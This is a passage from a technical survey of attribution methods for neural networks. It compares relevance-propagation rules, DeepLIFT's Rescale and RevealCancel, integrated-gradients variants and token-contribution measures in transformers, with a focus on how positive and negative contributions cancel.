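With the positive matrix, the difference between the two classes shrinks by a factor of 0.3 per layer, from 1 to 0.027 after three layers. Both units pass relevance to the same two units below, and without negative entries the part they share cannot cancel. With the signed matrix, the difference grows by a factor of 2.1 per layer, reaching 9.26 after three layers.

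The same growth makes signed maps noisy. If a small disturbance moves 0.1 of the starting relevance from one unit to the other, after three layers each value shifts by 0.93 under the signed matrix but by only 0.0027 under the positive one. The signed maps also contain large positive and negative values that add up to only 1.

However, negative entries don't guarantee that the class information survives. A matrix with the columns (1.1, −0.1) and (0.9, 0.1) multiplies the difference by 0.2 at each layer, which shrinks it faster than the positive matrix does.

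In a convolutional network, the convergence can be partly local. If each filter in a layer covers only one location, relevance mixes between the channels at that location but doesn't move to other locations. Later layers can still affect how much relevance each region gets, but not the pattern within it. Overlapping filters spread relevance across locations and gradually make the convergence global.

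Guided backpropagation needs a separate explanation because it applies ReLU to the backward signal itself, so its backward pass isn't a fixed matrix product. Sixt and colleagues cite theoretical work by Nie and colleagues indicating that the method tends to reconstruct the input image.

### Tests on trained networks

Sixt and colleagues checked whether this happens in VGG-16 and ResNet-50, using 200 ImageNet photographs. They compared the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen class. For the rules that converge, the structural similarity (SSIM) of the two maps was very close to 1. For the other methods, it was between 0.4 and 0.8.

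In the parameter-randomisation test, the converging rules gave similar maps even after the randomisation had reached the convolutional layers. Randomising only the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of the whole map, which a rank-1 product allows. The comparison therefore also included the inverted map, and the reported similarity is the higher of the two.

Their third test is more convincing, because SSIM can be misleadingly high where both maps are dim. They replaced the relevance at a late layer with two unrelated random vectors, passed both back, and measured the cosine similarity of the results, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Nearly all the modified rules reached at least 0.99. The exceptions included the basic rule and DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative relevance mix. For the positive-only rule, the median was above 0.999999 even in a network with six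 layers.

The alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ also converged, although it keeps negative terms. With $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 4$, convergence was weaker on VGG-16 but still considerable on ResNet-50. Larger values can prevent convergence, but they make the maps noisier. In convolutional layers, the researchers computed the cosine similarity separately at each location, so two classes can have values near 1 there and still emphasise different regions.

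Khakzar and colleagues compared positive propagation with signed counterparts on VGG-16, using the same class correlation and pointing games as for the Grad-CAM variants. They also tested RectGrad, which passes a gradient through a unit only if the product of activation and gradient exceeds a threshold.

| Method | Correlation between classes | Pointing game (%) | Restricted game (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
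| Guided backpropagation | 0.99 | 48.7 | 47.5 |
| Plain gradient | 0.44 | 52.7 | 45.1 |
| RectGrad | 0.99 | 51.2 | 50.0 |
| RectGrad with the threshold on the magnitude | 0.72 | 59.5 | 53.8 |
| Positive-only relevance | 0.99 | 50.6 | 50.0 |
| Basic relevance rule | 0.59 | 51.1 | 44.2 |

For each of the three positive methods, the maps for the most likely and least likely classes are almost identical, with a correlation of 0.99. In the restricted game, which uses the top class's map for every object, the accuracy of these methods falls by only about one point, compared with about 6 to 8 points for the signed versions.

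The modified RectGrad uses the absolute value only to decide which gradients pass, and those gradients keep their sign. This change improves all the class-sensitivity results and gives the best score in the original game. Using absolute values to select contributions is therefore much less harmful here than replacing the contributions with their absolute values.

The signed methods are still far from ideal. Correlations of 0.44 and 0.59 are high for maps of opposite extremes, and the basic rule is barely better than the positive-only rule at pointing to the right object. Grad-CAM did much better on both measures. Khakzar and colleagues acknowledge that the signed maps also look insensitive to the class for many images.

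### The case for favouring positive relevance

Positive rules are attractive in practice because they reduce noise. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares several methods on ViT-B/16, a transformer that classifies images. The table gives results for 565 photographs (200 for the noise test). The localisation score measures how much of the relevance falls inside the object's outline. Pixel flipping measures how much of the prediction remains as the highest-ranked pixels are removed, up to 20 per cent of the image. The last column measures the largest change in the map under small changes to the input. Lower is better for pixel flipping and the last column.

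| Method | Localisation | Pointing game (%) | Pixel flipping | Change under noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.411 | 36.1 | 8.08 | 1.290 |
| Alpha-beta, $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ | 0.509 | 72.4 | 6.97 | 0.166 |
| Gamma, $\gamma = 2$ | 0.644 | 87.3 | 6.64 | 0.300 |

Both relevance rules beat the plain gradient on every measure. Their advantage isn't only visual, because pixel flipping doesn't give a map a better score merely for covering the object. The gamma rule's lead over the alpha-beta rule is less certain, because the researchers chose the gamma rule's settings for good localisation and left the alpha-beta rule at fixed values.

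However, a map can pass the noise test because it reacts little to any change, which also makes it fail the randomisation test. The alpha-beta map changed least under small input changes, but it also kept the most structure after the researchers randomised the entire network, with a rank correlation of 0.454. The paper also compared the routes by which relevance travels through the network. Randomisation changed these routes completely even where the final maps stayed similar, so much of the difference disappears when the routes are summed at the pixels.

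Localisation is also weak evidence by itself. Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) note in *HiLRP*, a study of relevance rules for vision transformers, that a fixed blob in the middle of the picture does extremely well in the pointing game on data with large, centred objects, even though the blob doesn't depend on the model.

Binder and colleagues, who found that guided backpropagation and relevance propagation did better than gradients in an occlusion test, give another reason not to read too much into failed randomisation tests. Many networks have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one convolutional layer near the output of ResNet-34, the new logits were still clearly correlated with the original ones. The relevance that passed through the randomised layer changed a lot, but the larger share went through the skip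 connection and stayed almost the same, so a faithful map should also stay almost the same.

VGG-16, which has no skip connections, showed a similar pattern. With five different sets of random weights above layer 12, facial features and the outline of a fish remained prominent, while grass and the surface of a lake remained unimportant. The activations of layer 12 already contained these differences.

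This is a good defence against the randomisation test, but it doesn't address the tests that change only the class. In those, the network stays intact and its logits for the two classes differ. Some similarity is reasonable, since a patch that the early layers filter out should be blank for every class. But evidence for the top class will often be evidence against the lowest one, and two maps with a correlation of 0.99 can show almost none of that difference.

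Sixt and colleagues suggest the problem went unnoticed for so long partly because most standard image datasets have one labelled object per picture. They also accept that class-insensitive maps can suit some uses, such as finding signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where local features are predictive and the images contain little conflicting evidence.

### Using different rules in different layers

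A popular compromise keeps the signs near the output and favours positive relevance nearer the input. Binder and colleagues used the basic rule in the dense layers of VGG-16 and the gamma rule in its convolutional layers, with $\gamma$ ranging from 1.0 down to 0.01.

Sixt and colleagues tested the basic rule for dense layers combined with the alpha-beta rule for convolutional ones. On VGG-16, the maps did change when they randomised the weights. The dense layers could affect which regions were bright, but the details inside each region hardly changed, because the convergence began as soon as the alpha-beta rule was applied.

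The mixture didn't solve the problem on ResNet-50. That network averages its last convolutional layer over all locations, so the backward pass sends the same gradient vector to each of them. The layer has only 7 × 7 locations, and a few overlapping filters mix almost every location with the others. Whether a mixture of rules helps can therefore depend on the architecture.

Contrastive methods subtract one class's map from another's. In the two-unit example, this would leave (0.027, −0.027) after three layers, which software can rescale into a clear red and blue pattern. However, the subtraction comes after the layers have averaged away most of the difference between the maps. Sixt and colleagues conclude that it improves class sensitivity without removing the convergence.

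### Weakening negative terms without removing them

The gamma rule makes the compromise within each layer. When activations are non-negative, it shrinks negative contributions by a factor of $1 + \gamma$ relative to positive ones. A's and B's contributions are equal in size, so B's relevance is 80 per cent as large as A's at $\gamma = 0.25$ and half as large at $\gamma = 1$.

The alpha-beta rule, by contrast, fixes in advance the total relevance given to positive and to negative contributions. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, the negative contributions always receive half as much relevance as the positive ones. If a unit with relevance 1 receives contributions of +100 and −0.01, the rule gives +2 to the first and −1 to the second, although the second hardly affects the unit.

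For their occlusion tests, Binder and colleagues therefore set $\beta$ separately for each unit. If its positive contributions add up to $P$ and the sizes of its negative ones to $N$, they require

$$\frac{\beta}{1+\beta} = \frac{N}{P}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \beta = \frac{N}{P-N},$$

and cap $\beta$ at 3. (The paper prints $P + N$ in the last denominator, but then $\beta$ could never reach the cap.) Inserting this value into the alpha-beta rule gives back the basic rule exactly. Their version is thus the basic rule with a limit on how far nearly cancelling contributions can inflate the relevance, which targets the noise directly and leaves the sign in place.

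### absLRP and Attribution Equilibrium

Vukadin, Afrić and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Attribution-Based Neural Network Explainability through Relative Absolute Magnitude Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, keep only positive contributions but change what they divide by. Their rule, absLRP, is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\left|\sum_k z_{kj}\right| + \epsilon}\,R_j .$$

It gives about 3, 0 and 1 for A, B and C. These are the rectified contributions in their original sizes, so they add up to 4 instead of 1.

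The absLRP paper justifies the change with a small network that has two inputs, both equal to 1, and two hidden units. The inputs contribute 2 and −1 to the first hidden unit, and −5 and 6 to the second. Each hidden unit therefore has an activation of 1, and the output is their sum, 2. The positive-only rule gives both inputs a relevance of 1. absLRP gives them 2 and 6, which reflects the second input's much larger positive contribution.

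In this example, both rules present the first input as evidence for the output, even though its signed contributions sum to 2 − 5 = −3. The second input's sum to −1 + 6 = +5. Removing the first input raises the output from 2 to 6, because the second hidden unit then receives the +6 without the −5.

To make the maps depend on the class, Vukadin and colleagues start with a relevance of 1 for the target and $-1/N$ for each other class, where $N$ is here the number of classes. Negative relevance can therefore pass through the network even though negative contributions can't. Each absLRP matrix is still non-negative. Apart from $\epsilon$, it is the positive-only matrix with its columns rescaled, so the reasoning behind the rank-1 theorem gives no reason to expect absLRP to avoid convergence. Vukadin and colleagues report better results than existing methods on VGG, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer,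 using a combined score they designed.

Other methods keep both signs of relevance but ignore the signs of the weights. Their forerunner, *Relative Attributing Propagation* (2019), weights the positive and negative parts of each unit's input by their share of the total magnitude, then subtracts a uniform amount to correct the total. Vukadin and colleagues call that uniform subtraction arbitrary.

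Nam and Lee (2022) developed the idea further in *Gradient Hedging for Intensively Exploring Salient Interpretation beyond Neuron Activation*. The later version, *Illuminating Salient Contributions in Neuron Activation With Attribution Equilibrium*, names the method Attribution Equilibrium. In the 2022 version, the method starts at a late convolutional layer with the same weighted activations as Grad-CAM, before they are summed or rectified. It rescales the positive and negative parts to the same total size and can then give the positive part up to twice the weight. It propagates each part back separately, in proportion to activation times the absolute weight. It repeats the rescaling at every layer and also subtracts a small uniform amount so that areas with almost no relevance become negative.

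In the example, A, B and C would get 3/7, 3/7 and 1/7 of a positive relevance in the main step. B gets as much as A, even though B lowers the unit's value. The sign in the finished map therefore mainly shows whether relevance came from the positive or negative part of the starting map. It doesn't show whether a pixel raises or lowers the score, although the usual red and blue colours suggest it does.

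The rescaling may also explain why the maps stay sensitive to the class. The positive two-unit matrix turns (1, −1) into (0.3, −0.3), and restoring the total size of each part turns this back into (1, −1). But in a layer with thousands of units, rescaling can't recover detailed patterns that the averaging has removed.

In the pointing game on PASCAL VOC 2007, the method scored 87.8 per cent with VGG-16, against 86.6 for Grad-CAM and 75.8 for guided backpropagation. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM was slightly ahead, with 90.3 against 89.7. About 12 per cent of the pixels in the method's VGG-16 maps were positive, compared with about 70 per cent for Grad-CAM, so its maps were much more concentrated. In an ablation on VGG-16, the two separate streams alone scored 83.9 per cent, and adding the uniform subtraction raised this to 87.2. A good part of the method's success therefore comes from the subtraction,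 which pushes weak areas below zero, rather than from how it treats opposing contributions.

### Current practice with transformers

Recent work on transformers mostly keeps negative contributions, and language models commonly use the epsilon rule for ordinary linear layers. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) uses this rule, as does *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026), which applies relevance propagation to models that process both text and images. *RelP* (2025) offers the basic, epsilon and gamma rules, and recommends epsilon to reduce noise and gamma to emphasise positive contributions.

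Attribution rules for vision models tend to favour positive weights only mildly. Nishankar and colleagues derive positive-only rules for the layers that merge neighbouring image patches, but in practice they use the gamma rule with $\gamma = 0.25$. They lower $\gamma$ to 0.05 for the deep convolutional layers of one model family. A purely positive rule seems to work badly in vision models. According to Vukadin and colleagues, earlier researchers who applied it throughout a vision transformer got poor results and kept it only as a baseline.

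Nishankar and colleagues argue that $\gamma$ trades visual quality against sign balance without affecting validity, because relevance is conserved at every value of $\gamma$. This is a narrow meaning of validity, since the positive-only rule also conserves relevance, yet its maps barely distinguish between classes.

Transformers also need a rule for attention, which sets how much each token or patch draws from the others. AttnLRP passes relevance back through the calculation of the attention weights. A simpler approach treats these weights as constants and passes relevance only through the values they multiply. Nishankar and colleagues found that the simpler approach retained 0.82 of the relevance and AttnLRP only 0.29, although AttnLRP was better at locating objects in one model. A low relevance total in a transformer can therefore come from the attention rule, even if no step has discarded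 negative contributions.

The gamma rule also works differently in transformers. It boosts positive weights, which is the same as boosting positive contributions only if the activations are non-negative, as they are after a ReLU. Many transformer layers receive activations of both signs, so the rule strengthens some of the negative contributions it is supposed to weaken. For example, an activation of −2 with a weight of +1 contributes −2, and $\gamma = 0.25$ changes this to −2.5 before the division.

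## Keeping separate totals for positive and negative contributions, and what cancellation hides

Boosting or blocking contributions of one sign changes the balance between evidence for and against a class. A method can instead keep separate totals at each unit for the contributions that raise its value and those that lower it, so that they don't cancel.

### DeepLIFT's two rules

DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input, which is another name for a baseline. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, write $\Delta x$ for the difference between the two. They divide a unit's contribution to the target by $\Delta x$ to get a multiplier, which works like a gradient measured over a finite distance. Multipliers combine across layers by the same chain rule as gradients:

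$$m_{x_i \to t} = \sum_j m_{x_i \to y_j}\, m_{y_j \to t}.$$

In a linear step, each input contributes its weight times its $\Delta x$. For a nonlinear function $f$, such as ReLU, DeepLIFT separately adds up the positive contributions to the function's input, $\Delta x^+$, and the negative ones, $\Delta x^-$, so $\Delta x^-$ is a negative number. It then uses one of two rules to divide the change in the output, $\Delta y$, between the two sums.

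The Rescale rule divides the change in proportion:

$$\Delta y^+ = \frac{\Delta y}{\Delta x}\,\Delta x^+, \qquad \Delta y^- = \frac{\Delta y}{\Delta x}\,\Delta x^- .$$

The RevealCancel rule measures what each group does on its own and what it does after the other group has arrived, then averages the two effects. With $x^0$ as the reference value,

$$\Delta y^+ = \tfrac12\big[f(x^0+\Delta x^+) - f(x^0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[f(x^0+\Delta x^-+\Delta x^+) - f(x^0+\Delta x^-)\big],$$

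$$\Delta y^- = \tfrac12\big[f(x^0+\Delta x^-) - f(x^0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[f(x^0+\Delta x^++\Delta x^-) - f(x^0+\Delta x^+)\big].$$

These are the Shapley values of a game with two players, the positive group and the negative group. Two groups can be ordered in only two ways, so the rule takes little computation however many inputs the unit has.

### The minimum of two inputs

The network $o = i_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(i_1 - i_2)$ computes the smaller of its two inputs. Let $i_1 = 5$ and $i_2 = 3$, with a reference of 0 for both. The hidden unit receives +5 and −3, so its activation is 2 and the output is 5 − 2 = 3.

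Under Rescale, the hidden unit's input and output both change by 2, so the multiplier is 1 and the +5 and −3 pass through unchanged. Because the output subtracts the hidden unit, the first input gets 5 − 5 = 0 and the second gets −(−3) = 3.

Under RevealCancel, the +5 raises the ReLU from 0 to 5 if it is added first and from 0 to 2 if it is added after the −3, so its average effect is 3.5. The −3 has no effect if it is added first, because the ReLU is already at 0, and lowers the ReLU from 5 to 2 if it is added second, so its average effect is −1.5. The first input therefore gets 5 − 3.5 = 1.5, and the second gets −(−1.5) = 1.5.

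Both sets of contributions add up to 3. Setting either input to 0 lowers the output from 3 to 0, so Rescale's contribution of zero for $i_1$ does not mean that the model ignores $i_1$. Integrated gradients has the same problem, while RevealCancel matches the Shapley values.

If the inputs are swapped, so that $i_1 = 3$ and $i_2 = 5$, the hidden unit receives +3 and −5 and its output stays at 0. Rescale passes no contribution through a unit whose activation hasn't changed, so $i_1$ gets 3 and $i_2$ gets 0. RevealCancel splits the unit's zero change into +1.5 and −1.5, and each input again gets 1.5.

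DeepLIFT normally assigns the positive and negative parts of a unit's change to the same total in the next unit, based on the signs of the net change and the weight. For example, a unit with parts of +3.5 and −1.5 has a net change of +2, so through a positive weight both parts go into the next unit's positive total. When the net change is zero, a special rule divides the weight equally between the next unit's positive and negative totals. DeepLIFT therefore keeps two totals at each unit, but it doesn't keep positive and negative contributions separate throughout the network.

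### When Rescale is the better choice

RevealCancel can also assign contributions where a user would rather see none. Suppose a unit responds only to inputs above 4, so $f(x) = \max(0, x - 4)$, and it receives +5 and −3. The sum is 2, so the unit stays off. Rescale gives both groups zero, while RevealCancel gives them +0.5 and −0.5 because the +5 alone would have switched the unit on. Shrikumar and colleagues prefer Rescale if inputs below the threshold are noise.

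They tested this on simulated DNA sequences of 200 letters, into which they inserted short patterns that the proteins GATA1 and TAL1 bind to. One of the network's tasks was to detect whether both patterns were present, which resembles the minimum function because neither pattern is enough without the other. For this task, gradient times input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with Rescale sometimes gave a strong TAL1 pattern a total of zero or less. Using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer corrected this. In the convolutional layers, however, Rescale gave less noisy results, probably because units there act as pattern detectors, and an inactive unit has detected no pattern.

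On handwritten digits, RevealCancel worked better throughout the network. Shrikumar and colleagues subtracted each pixel's contribution to a new digit from its contribution to the original one, then erased the pixels with the largest positive differences, up to 157 of them (20 per cent of the image). Over 1,000 images, RevealCancel was better than the other backpropagation methods at turning one digit into another, such as an 8 into a 3 or a 6, and replacing it with Rescale in various layers made the results worse. The choice of rule therefore depends on whether a unit stays off because meaningful positive and negative inputs cancel or just because its input is weak.

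### One formula for several rules

Deng and colleagues show that RevealCancel, deep Taylor decomposition and the alpha-beta rule differ only in how they choose $\Delta y^+$ and $\Delta y^-$. If input $i$ contributes $\Delta z_i$ to a unit with relevance $R_j$, all three methods give it

$$R_i = \frac{\Delta z_i}{\Delta z^{\pm}}\cdot\frac{\Delta y^{\pm}}{\Delta y}\cdot R_j ,$$

with the plus sign if the contribution is positive and the minus sign if it is negative. $\Delta z^{\pm}$ is the total of the contributions with that sign. Deep Taylor decomposition sets $\Delta y^+ = \Delta y$ and $\Delta y^- = 0$. The alpha-beta rule sets them to $\alpha\Delta y$ and $-\beta\Delta y$.

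The table shows the results of these choices, and of Rescale for comparison, for the hidden unit that receives +5 and −3. The last column gives the contributions of $i_1$ and $i_2$ to the output when each method is used throughout the network.

| Method | $\Delta y^+$ | $\Delta y^-$ | Contributions to the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescale | 5 | −3 | 0, 3 |
| RevealCancel | 3.5 | −1.5 | 1.5, 1.5 |
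| Deep Taylor | 2 | 0 | 3, 0 |
| Alpha-beta, $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ | 4 | −2 | 0, 3 |

Deep Taylor decomposition gives all the relevance to $i_1$ because the hidden unit lowers the output and so receives none. The alpha-beta rule agrees with Rescale only by coincidence. With $\alpha = 1.5$ and $\beta = 0.5$, it would give 2.25 and 0.75.

Only RevealCancel gets its two parts by checking what the function does with each group.

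Deng and colleagues judge the methods by expanding the model's function as a Taylor series, a sum of products of the changes in the inputs. Because ReLU has a kink, they use a smooth approximation of it. Some terms in the series involve one feature, and others are interactions between several. By their definition, an assignment is correct if each feature gets all of its own terms and each interaction is divided only among the features in it. RevealCancel meets this definition, but deep Taylor decomposition and the alpha-beta rule do not, because they give features with positive contributions some of the effects of features with negative ones. Deng and colleagues consider both of these methods improper for attribution.

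This is a good argument against the two rules as measures of individual effects, but it doesn't settle the choice between Rescale and RevealCancel, because Rescale passes too. Rescale and RevealCancel differ in how they divide interactions between positive and negative inputs. For a term such as $x_1x_2^2$, Rescale gives one third to $x_1$ and two thirds to $x_2$, in proportion to their exponents. If the two inputs have opposite signs, RevealCancel gives each half.

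### Why DeepLIFT stays sensitive to later layers

DeepLIFT also separates positive from negative contributions, but it doesn't lose the information from later layers as positive-only rules do. Sixt and colleagues traced the difference to DeepLIFT's rule for linear layers. For units whose activation is above the reference, the rule is

$$m^+_l = W_+^\top m^+_{l+1} + W_-^\top m^-_{l+1},$$

where $W_+$ and $W_-$ contain a layer's positive and negative weights, and $m^+$ and $m^-$ are the multipliers for the positive and negative parts. The multipliers from the negative side of the layer above feed into the positive side of the layer below, through the negative weights. A similar rule works in the other direction.

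Suppose a unit is above its reference and connects to two units in the next layer with weights of +2 and −2. For one class, the multipliers of those two units are 1 and 1, so the lower unit gets 2 − 2 = 0. For another class, the multipliers are 1 and −1, so the lower unit gets 2 + 2 = 4. If only the positive weight counted, the lower unit would get 2 for both classes.

Sixt and colleagues tested a version of DeepLIFT with the two streams separated, so that the positive stream used only positive weights and the negative stream only negative ones. This version converged, as their theory predicted. The negative stream also converges because the product of two matrices without positive entries has no negative entries. Keeping two streams therefore preserves the class information only if the streams can affect each other.

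### A cancellation that no signed method can show

RevealCancel doesn't expose every cancellation. Let $f = (x_1 - x_2)^2$, with both inputs at 1 and a baseline of 0 for each. The output is 0 both at these values and at the baseline, so by completeness the two contributions must sum to 0. The function treats the inputs alike and they have the same value, so a symmetric method must give them equal contributions. Both contributions are therefore 0, although resetting either input alone to its baseline would raise the output to 1.

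Integrated gradients give 0 because the gradient with respect to $x_1$ is $2(x_1 - x_2)$, which is zero everywhere on the straight line from the baseline. RevealCancel gives 0 because the +1 from $x_1$ raises the square from 0 to 1 if it is added first and lowers it from 1 to 0 if it is added second, and these changes cancel. In the expanded function, $x_1^2 + x_2^2 - 2x_1x_2$, each input's own effect of +1 cancels its −1 share of the interaction.

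Cai and colleagues use this function to illustrate one possible reason why integrated gradients ranked pixels hardly better than random on Swin Transformer, an image classifier. They suggest averaging over several paths that deviate from the straight line. The two simplest change one input at a time.

| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Change $x_1$ first, then $x_2$ | +1 | −1 |
| Change $x_2$ first, then $x_1$ | −1 | +1 |
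| Average with signs | 0 | 0 |
| Average of magnitudes | 1 | 1 |
| Average positive part | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average negative part | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The signed average is again 0, as it must be for any set of paths that treats the inputs alike. The suggestion therefore doesn't solve the example that motivates it, though it may still help in practice with less symmetric functions, where using other paths can change the signed result.

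Cai and colleagues also credit this effect for the better results of smoothed integrated gradients, which add random noise to the points on the path. But for the squared difference, the noisy gradients also average to zero. Their other explanation for the failure is that the output is nearly flat along most of the path. This fits their finding that integrated gradients and gradient times input performed about equally on that model.

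Taking magnitudes before averaging shows that the model uses both inputs, and would distinguish them from an input it ignores. But the contributions then add up to 2 even though the output hasn't changed, and they no longer show a direction. They also don't show that removing both inputs together would leave the output at 0. The result depends on the choice of paths as well. Including the straight line as a third path would lower each value from 1 to 2/3.

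The separate averages of 0.5 and 0.5 avoid some of these losses because they show that the zero comes from two opposing effects, but they still depend on the paths.

### Images that excite and inhibit the same feature

Inside a network, separate totals can help to explain why a unit stays off. Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, study features in image classifiers, where a feature is a single unit or a combination of units that responds to some visual pattern. They multiply each activation $h_k$ in an earlier layer by the feature's gradient with respect to it, then add up the positive and negative products separately:

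$$E^+ = \sum_k \max(0, S_k), \qquad E^- = \sum_k \max(0, -S_k), \qquad S_k = h_k\,\frac{\partial v}{\partial h_k},$$

where $v$ is the feature's value before ReLU. To check that the products are meaningful, they compared $E^+ - E^-$ with the logits of 20 classes on the ImageNet validation images. The correlation was close to perfect through most hidden layers, but much lower when they started from pixels or when the network used batch normalisation, a step that rescales activations.

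They look for images in which both the positive and negative totals are large, because inhibition makes a difference there. If an image only inhibits a feature, ReLU turns the negative value into 0, but the feature would have been off even without the inhibition. If the image also excites the feature, inhibition stops it from activating incorrectly.

In InceptionV1, an image classifier, one unit detects curves of a particular orientation. Its positive and negative totals were both close to zero for patches of uniform colour. Both were large for other images, sometimes because an exciting curve and an inhibiting curve appeared in different places, and sometimes because some channels excited the unit while others inhibited it at the same place. Hamblin and colleagues draw excitation in red, inhibition in blue and places with both in green. They rectify before summing the channels, like some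 Grad-CAM variants, but they do it once for each sign, so the negative evidence is still visible.

People find it hard to guess what inhibits a feature from examples of what excites it. Hamblin and colleagues showed 48 participants six images that strongly excited a feature, then asked them to pick another exciting image and the most inhibiting one from a set of nine. Participants were good at finding the exciting image in every layer tested. They were significantly better at finding the inhibiting image in the first layer than in the middle and late layers. In the first layer, the opposite of a pattern is often the same pattern with its colours reversed.

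When its inputs are 0 or 1, the squared difference is the same as XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is on. Hamblin and colleagues trained small networks to compute XOR on several pairs of inputs. With enough hidden units, a pair with both inputs on excited the output through a unit that acted as OR and inhibited it through a unit that acted as AND. If those contributions are +1 and −1, the separate positive and negative totals are 1 and 1, even though each input's attribution must be 0.

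These totals describe how a particular network computes the function. Another network could compute XOR as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$. Both hidden units would then be off when both inputs are on, and both totals would be zero.

Large totals can also come from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units, so unrelated features overlap. Hamblin and colleagues trained networks to compute the absolute values of six inputs. Computing these exactly takes 12 hidden units. Each input affected only its own output in the network with 12 units, but with 10, 8 or 6, inputs also excited and inhibited unrelated outputs, and the two effects largely cancelled.

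Something similar may happen in full-sized networks. Twenty randomly chosen units in a layer of InceptionV1 shared almost none of the images that activated them most strongly. But in deep layers, many units often shared the images with the largest total contributions. Some of these images were in the top 100 for at least 15 of the 20 units, although they showed a single clear object, such as a dog's face. In those layers, large positive and negative totals are therefore weak evidence that an image contains something relevant to the unit.

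### Cancellation along the integration path

Opposing effects can also cancel between steps of a single path. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, tested whether that helps by restoring signs to a method that ignores them at each step. At step $k$, their method divides the change in the output, $\delta f^{(k)}$, among all features:

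$$c_i = \sum_k w_i^{(k)}\,\delta f^{(k)}, \qquad w_i^{(k)} = \frac{e^{g_i^2/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{g_j^2/\tau}},$$

where $g_i$ is the feature's gradient at that step and $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favour large gradients. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so the contributions still add up to the total change in the output. Squaring the gradient removes its sign. A contribution can be negative only if the output falls during some steps, and every feature shares the sign of a given step.

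For the four-feature model with score $3x_A - 3x_B + x_C$ and $\tau = 3$, the method gives 0.47 to A, 0.47 to B, 0.03 to C and 0.02 to the ignored feature D. These sum to 1 apart from rounding, but B, which lowers the score by 3, gets as much positive credit as A. Completeness alone therefore doesn't guarantee that the sign of a contribution has its usual meaning.

The signed version multiplies each weight by the sign of the gradient. B then gets −0.47 and D gets 0, but the contributions sum to only 0.03. Myana and colleagues compared the two versions on six image classifiers. Each cell gives the result without gradient signs, then with them. Intersection over union measures overlap with the object's outline. Lower is better only for deletion.

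| Model | Intersection over union | Pixel accuracy | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 0.12 → 0.18 | 0.71 → 0.51 | 0.69 → 0.41 | 0.49 → 0.75 |
| EVA-02 | 0.13 → 0.19 | 0.71 → 0.52 | 0.59 → 0.42 | 0.54 → 0.80 |
| MobileNetV4 | 0.16 → 0.22 | 0.65 → 0.53 | 0.41 → 0.31 | 0.36 → 0.70 |
| EfficientNet | 0.11 → 0.23 | 0.60 → 0.51 | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.46 → 0.71 |
| ResNet101 | 0.16 → 0.25 | 0.66 → 0.52 | 0.49 → 0.31 | 0.33 → 0.70 |
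| DeiT3 | 0.12 → 0.25 | 0.66 → 0.49 | 0.73 → 0.44 | 0.56 → 0.77 |

Restoring the signs improved the overlap on every model but worsened the other three measures. It also made the maps less stable. The largest change in a map under small changes to the input roughly doubled on ViT-Base and grew about 200-fold on DeiT3, partly because a gradient close to zero can easily change sign.

Myana and colleagues explain the trade-off by arguing that gradients on the object tend to keep the same sign along the path, while gradients on the background change sign repeatedly and cancel. The signed map therefore shows where the influence is consistent, and the unsigned map shows where the model is sensitive. Maps that show sensitivity score better on insertion and deletion, because a pixel can affect the final prediction even if its gradient changed sign earlier on the path.

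The improvement in overlap is weaker evidence for this explanation than it looks, because much of it may come from marking more of the image. If an object covers a third of an image, marking a random half of the pixels gives a pixel accuracy of 0.5 and an intersection over union of about 0.25, and the signed maps score close to that on both measures. The losses in insertion and deletion are harder to explain this way, and they suggest that the signs of individual gradients along the path are too unreliable to improve this method's ranking of pixels.

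## Token contributions in transformers

A transformer updates each token by adding up vectors that come from other tokens, and these vectors can partly cancel. They have hundreds of dimensions and no overall sign, so a method that reports one number per token needs a rule for which direction counts as positive and how to treat vectors that point the other way.

### One vector per token

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the output of an attention head for token $i$ as

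$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j).$$

Here $x_j$ is the current vector of token $j$, $f$ is a fixed transformation that the head has learned, and $\alpha_{ij}$ are the attention weights, which are never negative and add up to 1 over all $j$. The sum has one term per token.

Many earlier studies looked only at the attention weights. Kobayashi and colleagues instead measured the length (norm) of each term, because a large weight on a very short vector adds almost nothing. In the language model BERT, the token that separates two passages gets very large attention weights, but it contributes little by norm because its vectors tend to be short where its weights are large (the rank correlation is −0.69).

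A year later, *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) extended the analysis to the layer's residual connection, which carries a token's old vector past the attention step, and to the normalisation that rescales the result. If the scale is held at its actual value, the output is still a sum of one vector $T_j$ per token, plus a constant.

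### Three ways to turn a vector into a number

Suppose three tokens contribute the vectors (3, 0), (−3, 0) and (2, 0), so the updated vector is their sum, (2, 0). The table shows each token's score under three measures.

| Token's vector | Norm | ALTI, before normalising | Projection on the first axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| (−3, 0) | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 8 | 3 | 2 |

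The norm is the same for $v$ and $-v$, so it does not distinguish the first two tokens, although they cancel each other completely.

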